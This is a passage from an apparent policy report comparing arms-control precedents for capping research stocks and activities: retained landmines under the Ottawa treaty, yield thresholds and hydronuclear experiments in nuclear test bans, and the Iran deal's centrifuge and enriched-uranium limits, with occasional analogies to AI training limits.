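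Of the 32 states that held fewer than 1,000 mines each in 2020, 16 had the same number in the 2025 survey. Nine of those 16 had not published a report for 2024 by August 2025, so their figures may be out of date.

Bangladesh is the most telling failure, because its government does file reports. It declares 12,050 mines and no use, as it has for more than a decade. The campaign has objected to stocks like this one for years, but Bangladesh has kept its mines, and no one can make it show what they are for. Under the members' newest procedure, the treaty's president will "assist and engage" with a state that provides no information for two years running, but a state that reports on time does not trigger the procedure, even if its stock is excessive.

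Overdue stockpiles are a larger gap in the treaty's control of mines than research stocks. Greece keeps 5,497 mines for training, but it still has 261,347 others that it should have destroyed by 2008. Ukraine declares almost 3.4 million mines that it should have destroyed by 2010. Cutting Greece's training stock to a few hundred would make little difference while its overdue mines remain.

### The withdrawals

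The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing the "security situation in our region". Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) puts the remaining membership at 162 states, including three that joined recently.

Finland's departure removes 15,509 mines from the count, about 14 per cent of the total, so future surveys will show a sharp fall in retained mines even though no state has destroyed these. Finland also no longer has to report what it does with them, and it can now use as weapons mines that it was allowed to keep only for demining. Before Finland left, the campaign warned that its large stock was a particular concern because the government intended to lay mines along the Russian border.

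Finland's stock seems too small to amount to the abuse that critics of Article 3 had feared. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, so the stock would provide fewer than 12 mines per kilometre. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Finland plans to begin producing one million mines in 2028, and the old stock is less than 2 per cent of that number. It could help Finland to train soldiers or test a new design in the meantime, but it could not replace new production.

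The other four states had no research stock when they left, but Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, starting in 2026. These governments relied on lawful withdrawal, which takes six months, and on industry to obtain mines again, so a stricter limit on training mines would not have slowed any of them down much.

The withdrawals make the remaining members' record harder to interpret. The states that left had the strongest military reasons to want mines, so the remaining members are more likely to have stocks they have merely neglected. If the average stock falls over the next few years, that will be weak evidence that reporting has improved compliance.

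## How nuclear test bans dealt with small explosions for research

Nuclear test bans prohibit an activity that is itself research. A government explodes a warhead to learn whether it works or how to build a better one, so a rule based on purpose would not separate forbidden explosions from permitted ones. Negotiators have mostly argued about size instead. They measure an explosion by its yield, the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton equals 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

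Unlike a stock or flow limit, a cap on yield applies to each explosion separately, so a state can comply with it while testing every week. Splitting a large test into smaller ones gains a state less than splitting a large quantity of nerve agent into smaller batches, though, because ten 100-kiloton tests do not show whether a one-megaton warhead works.

### Safety experiments during a moratorium

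The United States suspended nuclear testing on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union joined the moratorium after two more tests in November. Within a year, American designers found that some of their newest warheads might not be safe. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a short history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes how the laboratory responded.

A warhead contains ordinary high explosive, which compresses uranium or plutonium to start a nuclear chain reaction. A plane crash could set off this explosive at a single point. Designers wanted every warhead to be "one-point safe", meaning that such an accident would cause no appreciable nuclear yield. The computers of the 1950s could not reliably calculate whether a design met this standard, so the laboratories checked with nuclear tests. More than a third of the 29 tests that Los Alamos ran on its new designs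 from 1955 to 1957 were for safety. In June 1959 two designers reported that the outcome seemed to depend on exactly where the explosion began, which cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems already in service.

Los Alamos proposed hydronuclear experiments, in which scientists set off a weapon's high explosive around so little uranium or plutonium that the nuclear reaction releases almost no energy. They would start with an amount too small to react and add a little each time until they detected a reaction. They could use the results to judge how the complete warhead would behave in an accident. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission assured President Eisenhower that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower approved the series, and Washington told the laboratory that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

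Los Alamos ran 35 of these experiments from January 1960, all underground. The largest had a nuclear yield equivalent to 0.4 pounds (about 180 grams) of TNT, roughly ten times as much as any other. The experiments showed that one weapon needed a safer design, which the laboratory happened to have tested before the moratorium. After an American bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966, the high explosive in two of its four hydrogen bombs exploded without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a sizeable nuclear yield would have been over a thousand times as likely without the new design. They were defending their own laboratory's work, and outsiders cannot check the estimate, but it is still the best argument for a small exemption.

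The US government had also decided in secret that its own experiments were lawful. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos knew of them until Eisenhower's science adviser mentioned them in a 1976 memoir. During the Carter administration's negotiations with Britain and the Soviet Union over a complete test ban, American officials argued at length about such experiments and settled on allowing yields of up to 100 pounds, 250 times the largest at Los Alamos. An experiment can release more energy than its designers expect, which justifies some margin, but hardly one that large.

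### Measuring 150 kilotons

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Both countries had run many larger tests in the 1960s, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, and the cap stopped them from testing warheads of a megaton or more at full yield. It still allowed tests ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty in 1976 set the same cap for peaceful explosions, such as those for digging canals, so that neither side could test a larger weapon by calling it a peaceful explosion. It also limited the combined yield of any group of simultaneous explosions to 1,500 kilotons. Some proposals to limit AI training now cite the 150-kiloton cap as a precedent.

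The two governments had no direct way to measure each other's tests. They estimated yield from seismic waves, using a formula of this kind:

m = a + 0.75 × log10(Y)

Here *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *a* depends on the rock. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large one in yield. If *m* is too high by 0.1, the estimated yield is too high by 36 per cent, and an error of 0.23 doubles the estimate. Using the wrong value of *a* can cause an even larger error. Later estimates put *a* at about 4.05 for the Nevada test site and 4.45 for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the ground carries the waves better. An analyst who applied the Nevada value to a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have estimated its yield at about 500 kilotons.

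Even after a correction for the rock, estimates of a test's yield still contained random error. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a test at 150 kilotons would occasionally look like 300. If 95 per cent of estimates fell within that range, half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to break the limit, and about one in five would read above 200. A state that cheated by testing at 200 kilotons would have the same one-in-five chance of reading below 150. To keep the risk of a false accusation to one in forty, a cautious government would have had to stop at 75 kilotons, half the lawful amount.

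Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the negotiators agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. Van der Vink and Paine, writing on verification of the treaty, report that people commonly called this the "whoops" clause. The understanding did not define "slight", so applying the numerical limit came to depend partly on a standard open to interpretation, much as Bodansky would have expected.

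The treaty also required each side to give the other data on its test sites' geology and on a few past or new tests of known yield, which would have calibrated the formula. But neither government ratified it, so neither had to hand over the data. Both said in 1976 that they would respect the cap anyway. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Michael Krepon recalled in a post in *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection on the blog Arms Control Wonk, that the treaty remained stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The accusation was weak evidence of cheating, because a Soviet programme that tested right up to the limit would have produced many yield estimates above it even if it complied.

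Better measurement ended the dispute. In the Joint Verification Experiments, experts from each country assessed the other's methods for measuring yield. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, credits the experiments' success with leading to ratification. A 1990 protocol provided for on-site inspection of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons. For those above 50 kilotons, it added a more direct method, calculating the yield from the shock wave in the rock close to the explosion.

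The negotiators set these triggers, which resemble declaration thresholds, well below the cap. A state could have escaped direct measurement by announcing a test of 50 kilotons and secretly exploding 150, but even a seismic estimate that was too low by half would have been 75 kilotons, still above the announced yield. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The rules were little used after that. Russia says it has not tested since 1990, and the United States stopped in 1992.

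### Five thresholds for a comprehensive ban

Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in January 1994. By the end of that year, Arnett wrote for SIPRI, all the participants agreed that the ban should have no yield threshold, but they had not decided whether to allow hydronuclear experiments. The five recognised nuclear powers discussed this among themselves under the heading "activities not prohibited". UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks by the campaigner Rebecca Johnson, gives the yields each reportedly wanted to exempt.

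| State | Yield it wanted to exempt | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | Treated this amount as zero, with a margin for error |
| Britain | About 45 kg | Also wanted occasional safety tests |
| Russia | 10 tonnes | Wanted low-yield explosions left outside the ban |
| France | 100–300 tonnes | Wanted to be sure that its warheads stayed reliable |
| China | Perhaps 500 tonnes, if there had to be a threshold | Officially wanted no yield at all, except for peaceful explosions |

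The largest figure is more than 250,000 times the smallest. Only the American figure has a clear technical origin. American officials considered a warhead one-point safe if an accident had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a yield above 1.8 kilograms. Britain's 45 kilograms equals the 100 pounds that Carter's officials had chosen, and may well have come from that figure.

The governments gave safety and reliability as their reasons, but testing for each can require very different yields. Los Alamos had checked safety with yields equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. To find out whether an ageing warhead still works, scientists need a much larger explosion, because modern designs rely on a fusion reaction that starts only after considerable fission yield. France and Britain argued that the United States and Russia could retire a doubtful weapon because they had big, varied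 arsenals, but that France and Britain could not. They proposed to allow safety tests in "exceptional circumstances", and France suggested one every five or ten years.

A state's testing experience also affected how useful small explosions were to it. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* cites a count by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, of 1,030 American nuclear tests, 715 Soviet, 210 French, 45 British and 45 Chinese. A country that has carried out a thousand tests can check its computer models against an explosion of a few kilograms. The Acronym Institute reported that China feared it lacked the technology for such small tests, and so pressed for a ban on any weapon test that "releases nuclear energy". France had not yet perfected its simulations. Any low limit would therefore have favoured the Americans,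 and a limit high enough for France would have let every country develop new weapons.

In an influential report, the physicists Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued that explosions with yields of 100 to 200 tonnes let scientists study the fusion stage and partly check new warhead designs. Thorn and Westervelt had written that hydronuclear experiments contribute essentially nothing to designing such weapons. The two claims are compatible, and together they suggest that a cap of a few kilograms could have allowed safety research while blocking most weapon design. But such a cap would have been almost impossible to check, because nobody outside the test site could tell two kilograms from two tonnes, and the preparations for both could look like those for a larger test.

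In 1995 the Pentagon proposed a threshold of 500 tonnes, a compromise from the one kiloton that some American officials had wanted. Robert Bell of the National Security Council hoped it would end the dispute among the five nuclear powers, but it had the opposite effect in Geneva. Many governments without nuclear weapons had been willing to accept hydronuclear experiments in 1994, when they wanted a test ban before deciding whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1995 they made that treaty permanent. China exploded a bomb four days later, and in June France announced up to eight more tests. By the end of June, delegates were telling the nuclear powers that they had to choose between a ban with no threshold and continued testing.

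A scientific study and public protest weakened the case for a threshold that summer. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), a study by the JASON group of scientists who advise the US government, examined whether tests at various yields would add to confidence in the American stockpile. It became public on 4 August and concluded that explosions below a kiloton would be of only marginal use for keeping the stockpile safe. Meanwhile, shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine, and Americans sent more than 35,000 letters and messages to the White House and the Department of Energy.

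France accepted a zero-yield ban on 10 August, and President Clinton committed the United States to a "true zero yield ban" the next day. Britain followed in September, China by the end of March 1996 and Russia in May. Johnson's UNIDIR account gives campaigners much of the credit. She was a campaigner herself, as head of the Acronym Institute, so she may overrate their influence, but the dates fit her account.

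When Clinton accepted a zero-yield ban, he also promised the weapon laboratories long-term funding for simulation and kept a basic capability to resume testing. He said he would consider leaving the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for the safety or reliability of a critical type of warhead. Britain, France and Russia made similar statements. Concerns about safety and reliability had not won an exemption in the treaty, but they became a potential reason for leaving it.

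In negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China held out longest for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. The other governments refused to exempt explosions based on their purpose because any nuclear explosion can yield military knowledge. China settled for a clause that lets the treaty's first review conference consider allowing peaceful explosions, which would require consensus.

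### What zero left undefined

Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). It doesn't state a yield limit, not even zero, or define an explosion.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", a phrase negotiators took from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Until August 1995, American officials had been ready to sign almost the same words while reserving the right to explosions equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT. When Clinton announced that the United States would seek a zero-yield ban, Washington's interpretation changed but the text did not, so the ban on hydronuclear experiments depends on what governments said about Article I. Thorn and Westervelt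 had suggested defining a nuclear explosion as one that releases at least about as much energy per gram as high explosive. None of the Los Alamos experiments would count under that definition, and a government that adopted it could run more of them and claim to comply.

India had proposed a definition in June 1995 that covered any release of nuclear energy from compressing nuclear material. Australian, British and German diplomats derided it, partly because it would have banned experiments that use lasers to fuse tiny fuel pellets, which India itself wanted to develop. The United States considered any definition unnecessary and probably troublesome. According to its official analysis of the treaty, available as FAS's *Article I*, the ban covers only explosions and "not all activities involving a release of nuclear energy". The activities it lists as permitted include reactors, laser fusion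 and subcritical experiments, in which high explosive compresses plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The "zero" limit draws a sensible line between kinds of experiment rather than amounts of energy. In December 2022 a laser fusion shot at the National Ignition Facility in California released about three megajoules, equal to some 750 grams of TNT and four times the largest yield at Los Alamos in 1960–61. The fusion shot is lawful because it is a contained reaction in a pellet a few millimetres wide, while the Los Alamos experiment would now be banned because it used a weapon's explosive to compress the material.

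The zero limit solved the problem of verifying the 150-kiloton cap, because an accuser no longer has to measure a yield and defend the estimate, only to show that a nuclear explosion took place. For small explosions, though, that is just as hard. The test-ban organisation's monitors can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, so a state would have a fair chance of hiding any of the tests that the five governments had wanted to exempt.

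### Accusations below the detection limit

American officials have suspected for decades that Russia uses that gap. In March 2001 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence was bitterly divided over whether Russia was secretly running very low-yield tests (Congressional Research Service, 2001). The State Department accused Russia of low-yield tests again in 2024.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared others with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He accused China of decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal (quoted in Fox News' *US nuclear testing debate reignites after State Dept alleges China nuclear test*). His colleague Christopher Yeaw said that instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which was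 very unlikely to be anything but a single explosion. China called the allegations "outright lies", according to Malay Mail's *US accuses China of secret nuclear blasts* (2026).

In the formula for hard rock, with *a* at 4.45, that magnitude corresponds to roughly five tonnes of TNT if nothing muffled the explosion. In theory, a large enough cavity can weaken the signal by a factor of about 70, which would raise the estimated yield to nearly 400 tonnes. DiNanno's figure is therefore physically possible, but so is an ordinary blast of a few tonnes, and the formula is unreliable for such small events.

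The other evidence is also inconclusive. The test-ban organisation recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at the time in question but could not determine their cause, according to *Наистина ли Китай тества ядрени оръжия?*, the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg's version of an article from the American magazine *Responsible Statecraft*. Two events fit poorly with Yeaw's account of a single explosion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw no unusual activity in satellite images of the Chinese test site, though a small test in an existing tunnel might leave little to see.

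These accusations have become an argument for American tests. In October 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in their arms-control podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear testing, and that nobody could tell whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. In February Yeaw said that the United States would match the low-yield tests of China and Russia, but he gave no date and ruled out a return to huge atmospheric tests. He called the treaty a "fig leaf" if its monitors could not detect tests that nuclear states learn from.

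Yeaw is right that tests of a few hundred tonnes would be worth hiding, since Cochran and Paine thought designers could check new warheads in that range. But if the United States tested on an "equal basis" with secret tests, nobody could state the threshold, because it would depend on the American estimate of what rivals do. China has 45 tests on record and the United States has 1,030, so China would also probably gain more from open testing. The *Responsible Statecraft* article recommends that Washington give its evidence to the test-ban organisation and press for stricter verification.

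On-site inspections could help to settle such a case, but they cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. By September 2026, thirty years after the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty, 179 states had ratified it, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian daily Коммерсантъ. The United States and China have still not ratified it, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

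The United States is trying to improve detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that used ordinary explosives in a tunnel to imitate a muffled, or "decoupled", nuclear test. If such work lets monitors recognise smaller decoupled explosions, it will narrow the range of yields a state can test unnoticed, though a test of a few kilograms would probably still escape detection.

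## How the Iran nuclear deal capped research equipment and stock

In July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Germany. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016), Iran accepted limits meant to keep its nuclear programme peaceful, and the other countries lifted many of their sanctions. Unlike the test-ban negotiators, who had argued about the size of explosions, the Iran negotiators capped uranium and centrifuges. They based the main limits on how long Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb.

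### Why centrifuge research matters

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers want about 90 per cent. To enrich uranium, engineers turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in a centrifuge, a tall cylinder with a fast-turning inner part called the rotor. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, so the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only a little, so engineers connect many in a chain called a cascade. Research on better centrifuges shortens the time to a bomb even if the researchers keep none of the uranium they enrich, because they still have the design. A country whose new centrifuge does five times the work of its old one needs a fifth as many for the same output, much as better algorithms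 let AI developers train an equally capable model with less computation.

Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, is an old and unreliable design. By 2015 Iran was also testing several better models, from the IR-2m to the IR-8.

### The limits and their dates

The limits are in *Annex I*, the nuclear part of the deal, published by the European External Action Service (the EU's diplomatic service). Most applied from 16 January 2016, when the deal took effect.

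| What the deal limited | Limit | Due to lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent | January 2031 |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% | January 2031 |
| Machines producing enriched uranium | 5,060 IR-1s | January 2026 |
| IR-4 research | One single machine and one cascade of up to 10 | January 2026 |
| IR-5 research | One machine | January 2026 |
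| IR-6 and IR-8 research | Single machines and "intermediate" cascades, with up to 30 machines of each type from July 2024 | January 2026 |
| Places for testing with uranium | One pilot plant at Natanz | January 2031 |

Iran also had to do its research "in a manner that does not accumulate enriched uranium". A cascade splits uranium gas into an enriched stream and a depleted one. For ten years Iran had to weld the pipes from its IR-6 and IR-8 cascades so that the two streams mixed again, recreating the original material. Researchers could measure how well a machine worked but could not keep the enriched uranium it produced. The IAEA (2016), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that the welded pipes were in place on the day the deal took effect.

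The annex also let Iran run up to two single centrifuges of each of seven types without uranium. Iran could design new centrifuges on computers, including at universities, without limit, but it needed approval from the Joint Commission, the deal's supervisory body, before testing a prototype. The annex banned for 15 years any research on extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and it banned computer models of nuclear explosives with no end date. Neither ban needed a quantity limit, because Iran's civilian programme had little use for the work.

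Each year the IAEA had to confirm that the nature, scope and scale of Iran's enrichment research matched a long-term plan Iran had submitted. The judges in the whaling case similarly compared Japan's catch with its research plan, but Iran had agreed to the comparison in advance.

The deal loosened its research limits before ending them. Its main text, reproduced by NTI, sets limits for eight years, followed by "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace". From January 2024 Iran could build up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but without rotors until January 2026. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the first period ended. The lack of rotors made the surge smaller than that warning suggests, because rotors are among the hardest parts to make. Still, if an IR-6 has five times the capacity of an IR-1, the 400 IR-6s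 allowed over those two years would, once finished, add about 40 per cent to the capacity of the permitted 5,060 IR-1s.

### From a year to 5,060 machines

American officials estimated in 2015 that Iran needed two to three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They wanted that time to be at least a year, so that other governments could detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond with diplomacy, sanctions or force. To calculate how many centrifuges Iran could run under that limit, they needed to know how much uranium a bomb requires and how quickly a centrifuge produces it.

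The IAEA usually measures the first by the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. A skilled designer could probably make one with less. Cochran and Paine argued in the 1990s that the IAEA's figure was far too high.

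The second depends on separative work, a measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium. The Joint Commission's papers, published in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l’Agence* (2017), give the standard formula. If a plant takes in *F* kilograms of uranium and divides it into *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of waste, then

work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

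V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

where *p*, *t* and *f* are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the feed. Suppose the feed is natural uranium and the waste still contains 0.4 per cent uranium-235. Then making one kilogram at 90 per cent takes 288 kilograms of feed, leaves 287 kilograms of waste and requires about 170 units of work. A significant quantity therefore takes about 4,730 units. The same papers credit an IR-1 with about one unit a year, which gives the following times.

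| Starting material | Work needed | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 4,730 units | 11 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67%, then natural uranium | 3,940 units | 9 months |
| 1,130 kg of gas at 3.67% | 1,760 units | 4 months |

Iran's IR-1s each performed somewhat less than one separative work unit a year, and operators would have needed time to reconnect the cascades, so the calculated nine months would have been roughly a year in practice. With the roughly 10,000 machines Iran was running before the deal and several tonnes of low-enriched gas, the 1,760 units would take about two months, which matches the earlier estimate.

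Enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent takes more than 60 per cent of the work of reaching 90 per cent, so a large stock of reactor-grade material would have cut the breakout time to four months even with Iran limited to 5,060 centrifuges. The 300-kilogram cap on that stock prevented Iran from doing most of the work in advance.

Thirty IR-6s at five separative work units each do 150 units a year, so they would need more than 30 years to make a significant quantity from natural uranium. The drafters could therefore allow that many machines. They mainly wanted to limit what Iran would learn, because a short cascade does not show everything about how a production cascade behaves. Iran already knew some of this from running 164-machine cascades of IR-2ms and IR-4s, which the deal made it dismantle.

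The annex based one limit on need instead. Iran had to offer for export any heavy water (used in some reactors) beyond its needs, which the annex estimated at 130 tonnes until its rebuilt research reactor started up and 90 tonnes afterwards. The other governments would supply the more dangerous 20 per cent uranium that fuels Iran's Tehran research reactor about five kilograms at a time, and only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had made the last batch into fuel or reactor targets. This linked the size of the stock to actual use, which the landmine treaty did not do.

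### What ordinary safeguards exempt

Most states have no cap on enrichment. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons instead accept IAEA inspections under agreements based on a 1972 model. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined from inspection. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts toward that limit by its uranium-235 content, while uranium below 20 per cent counts as its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment.

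One kilogram of uranium-235 is 4 per cent of a significant quantity, so exempt material would not be enough for a weapon unless many states pooled their allowances. The exemption covers about 1.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, but 148 kilograms enriched to 3.67 per cent. Iran's cap of 300 kilograms of gas is equivalent to about 203 kilograms of uranium, so an ordinary state could in theory keep nearly three-quarters as much without inspection.

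Exceeding the ordinary limit means only that inspectors start counting the material, as with a declaration threshold, but exceeding Iran's limit breached the deal even though inspectors could see all the material. The model agreement also guards against splitting by requiring inspections to apply again to exempt material if a state wants to process or store it with inspected material.

### What counted towards 300 kilograms

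Uranium sticks to pipes and ends up in sludge, rags and laboratory glassware. The annex counted uranium hexafluoride "or the equivalent in different chemical forms", which seems to include these residues. The Joint Commission, made up of Iran, the six powers and the EU, had to decide whether they counted.

Ten days before the deal took effect, the Commission agreed to leave several things out of the stock, including solid and liquid waste that it considered unrecoverable, contamination in laboratories that had handled uranium enriched to near 20 per cent, and laboratory standards and samples containing up to six kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 5 per cent and one kilogram enriched to near 20 per cent. The standards and samples were a minor exclusion, since they count as little more than a quarter of a kilogram under the ordinary safeguards formula. The waste was a larger one, and Iran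 had to keep it under IAEA safeguards and could not, for 15 years, build a plant to recover the uranium.

The public did not know about this until September. Albright and Stricker (2016), in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, cited an unnamed senior official as saying that Iran would have exceeded 300 kilograms without the exemption for waste. They argued that a state rushing to build a bomb might recover uranium that would not normally be worth recovering. The Obama administration denied the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *White House slams report of secret Iran deal exemptions*. Albright and Stricker's Institute for Science and International Security replied in *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper* that even a small exemption would make it harder to refuse the next one.

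The amounts were probably too small to affect the breakout time much. Iran had more than 100 kilograms of waste containing low-enriched uranium when it agreed to the deal, according to *Iran, 6 powers make public restricted nuke deal documents*, an Associated Press report published by Fox News. Even if Iran had recovered the equivalent of 100 kilograms of gas at 3.67 per cent, it would have saved about 260 units of separative work, or less than three weeks of enrichment with 5,060 IR-1s.

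The concern about precedent was stronger, because the next request came within months. Albright and Stricker estimated that an idle plant that had turned enriched gas into powder still held 100 to 200 kilograms of enriched uranium in its pipes and tanks, which did count toward the stock limit. In January 2017 the Joint Commission (2017) decided that Iran could flush the equipment with depleted uranium until the output was no richer than natural uranium. The residue would then stop counting, and the material would not count during the flushing, for up to 120 days. Albright, in *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran’s Hold Up Material*, welcomed the attempt to dilute the uranium, which had not been required for the waste, but asked why the decision also banned a recovery plant if the mixing was irreversible.

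The Commission decided that low-enriched uranium irradiated in the Tehran reactor did not count toward the stock limit as long as it gave off at least one rem of radiation an hour at a distance of one metre. Inspectors could check this with an instrument. Material this radioactive is dangerous to handle and harder to process, so the reading indicates how difficult it would be to use.

Iran got around the heavy-water figure by storing its excess in Oman, with the Commission's approval, while it looked for buyers. The material remained under Iranian control. Iran's plant meanwhile produced more than 25 tonnes a year, compared with an expected 16.

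Secrecy made these decisions look worse. The Commission kept its work confidential by default, and the eight documents it released in December 2016 were the first of its decisions to become public, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. The IAEA also published less than before. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Veil* shows that the agency replaced detailed figures for low-enriched gas with a statement that the stock did not exceed 300 kilograms. Outsiders therefore could not see how close Iran was to the cap or what the Commission had left out of the total.

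### The order in which the limits fell

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then began to break them in stages. It said it would reverse these steps if it got the promised economic benefits.

| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded 300 kg of stock, then enriched above 3.67% |
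| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research and began to keep the enriched uranium its research machines produced |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site where the deal had banned it |
| January 2020 | Announced that it would observe no limit on the number of machines |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% |
| February 2021 | Made a few grams of uranium metal and cut back inspections |
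| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% |

Iran could have undone the first two breaches in weeks by diluting the extra uranium or shipping it abroad, as it had done with several tonnes before the deal took effect. The research breach could not be undone this way, because Iran went on to build and run full cascades of IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges, and its engineers learned how to make them in quantity and keep them working.

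The Natanz pilot plant, a research site under the deal, also became a production site. Iran first enriched to 60 per cent there, in cascades of IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges, types the deal had allowed it to test at the plant. The deal's ban on accumulating enriched uranium had relied on how the cascades were piped, so Iran could start accumulating it by changing the pipes.

Once Iran had a stock of 60 per cent uranium, a small number of machines could produce a significant quantity at 90 per cent much faster. That step takes only about 60 separative work units if the waste is left at 20 per cent. The 30 IR-6s that the deal would have allowed for research could do it in about five months, compared with more than 30 years starting from natural uranium. The research cap was therefore safe only while the stock cap held. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, put Iran's breakout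 time at about 12 days.

In the 2021 and 2022 talks on reviving the deal, governments could discuss exporting uranium and storing or destroying machines, but Iran would have kept the knowledge it had gained. American officials reportedly concluded that the old limits would no longer keep Iran a full year from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, partly because it could install its better machines quickly. Caps on declared equipment also don't cover a secret plant, and experience with the better machines makes such a plant easier to hide because it needs fewer machines. Making a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in a year from natural uranium takes about 4,700 IR-1s, but fewer than 1,000 machines that each do five separative work units a year.

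A stricter research cap in 2015 might have slowed this learning, but it could not have prevented it. Iran had run advanced cascades before the deal, and it gained most of its experience in producing and operating advanced machines after it stopped observing the caps. For about three and a half years, the caps limited Iran to testing a few dozen machines at most. Even if everyone had kept to the deal, the limits on machine numbers would have ended in January 2026.

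### Sanctions, war and lost inspections

According to SIPRI, UN Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal in 2015 and ended the provisions of the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran. Those resolutions had ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment-related work, including research and development. Resolution 2231 also contained a "snapback" procedure that let a participant in the deal restore the old orders and sanctions without facing a veto.

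In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the snapback of UN sanctions because Iran had not entered direct talks with Washington, resumed full cooperation with inspectors or accounted for its highly enriched uranium, according to *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report in Castanet. The sanctions returned in September 2025, three weeks before the Security Council's powers under Resolution 2231 were due to expire. In the European view, this changed the law from capping Iran's centrifuge research to forbidding it. Iran, Russia and China rejected the snapback as invalid.

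The IAEA last estimated, before the June attacks, that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors have not been able to verify any of it since.

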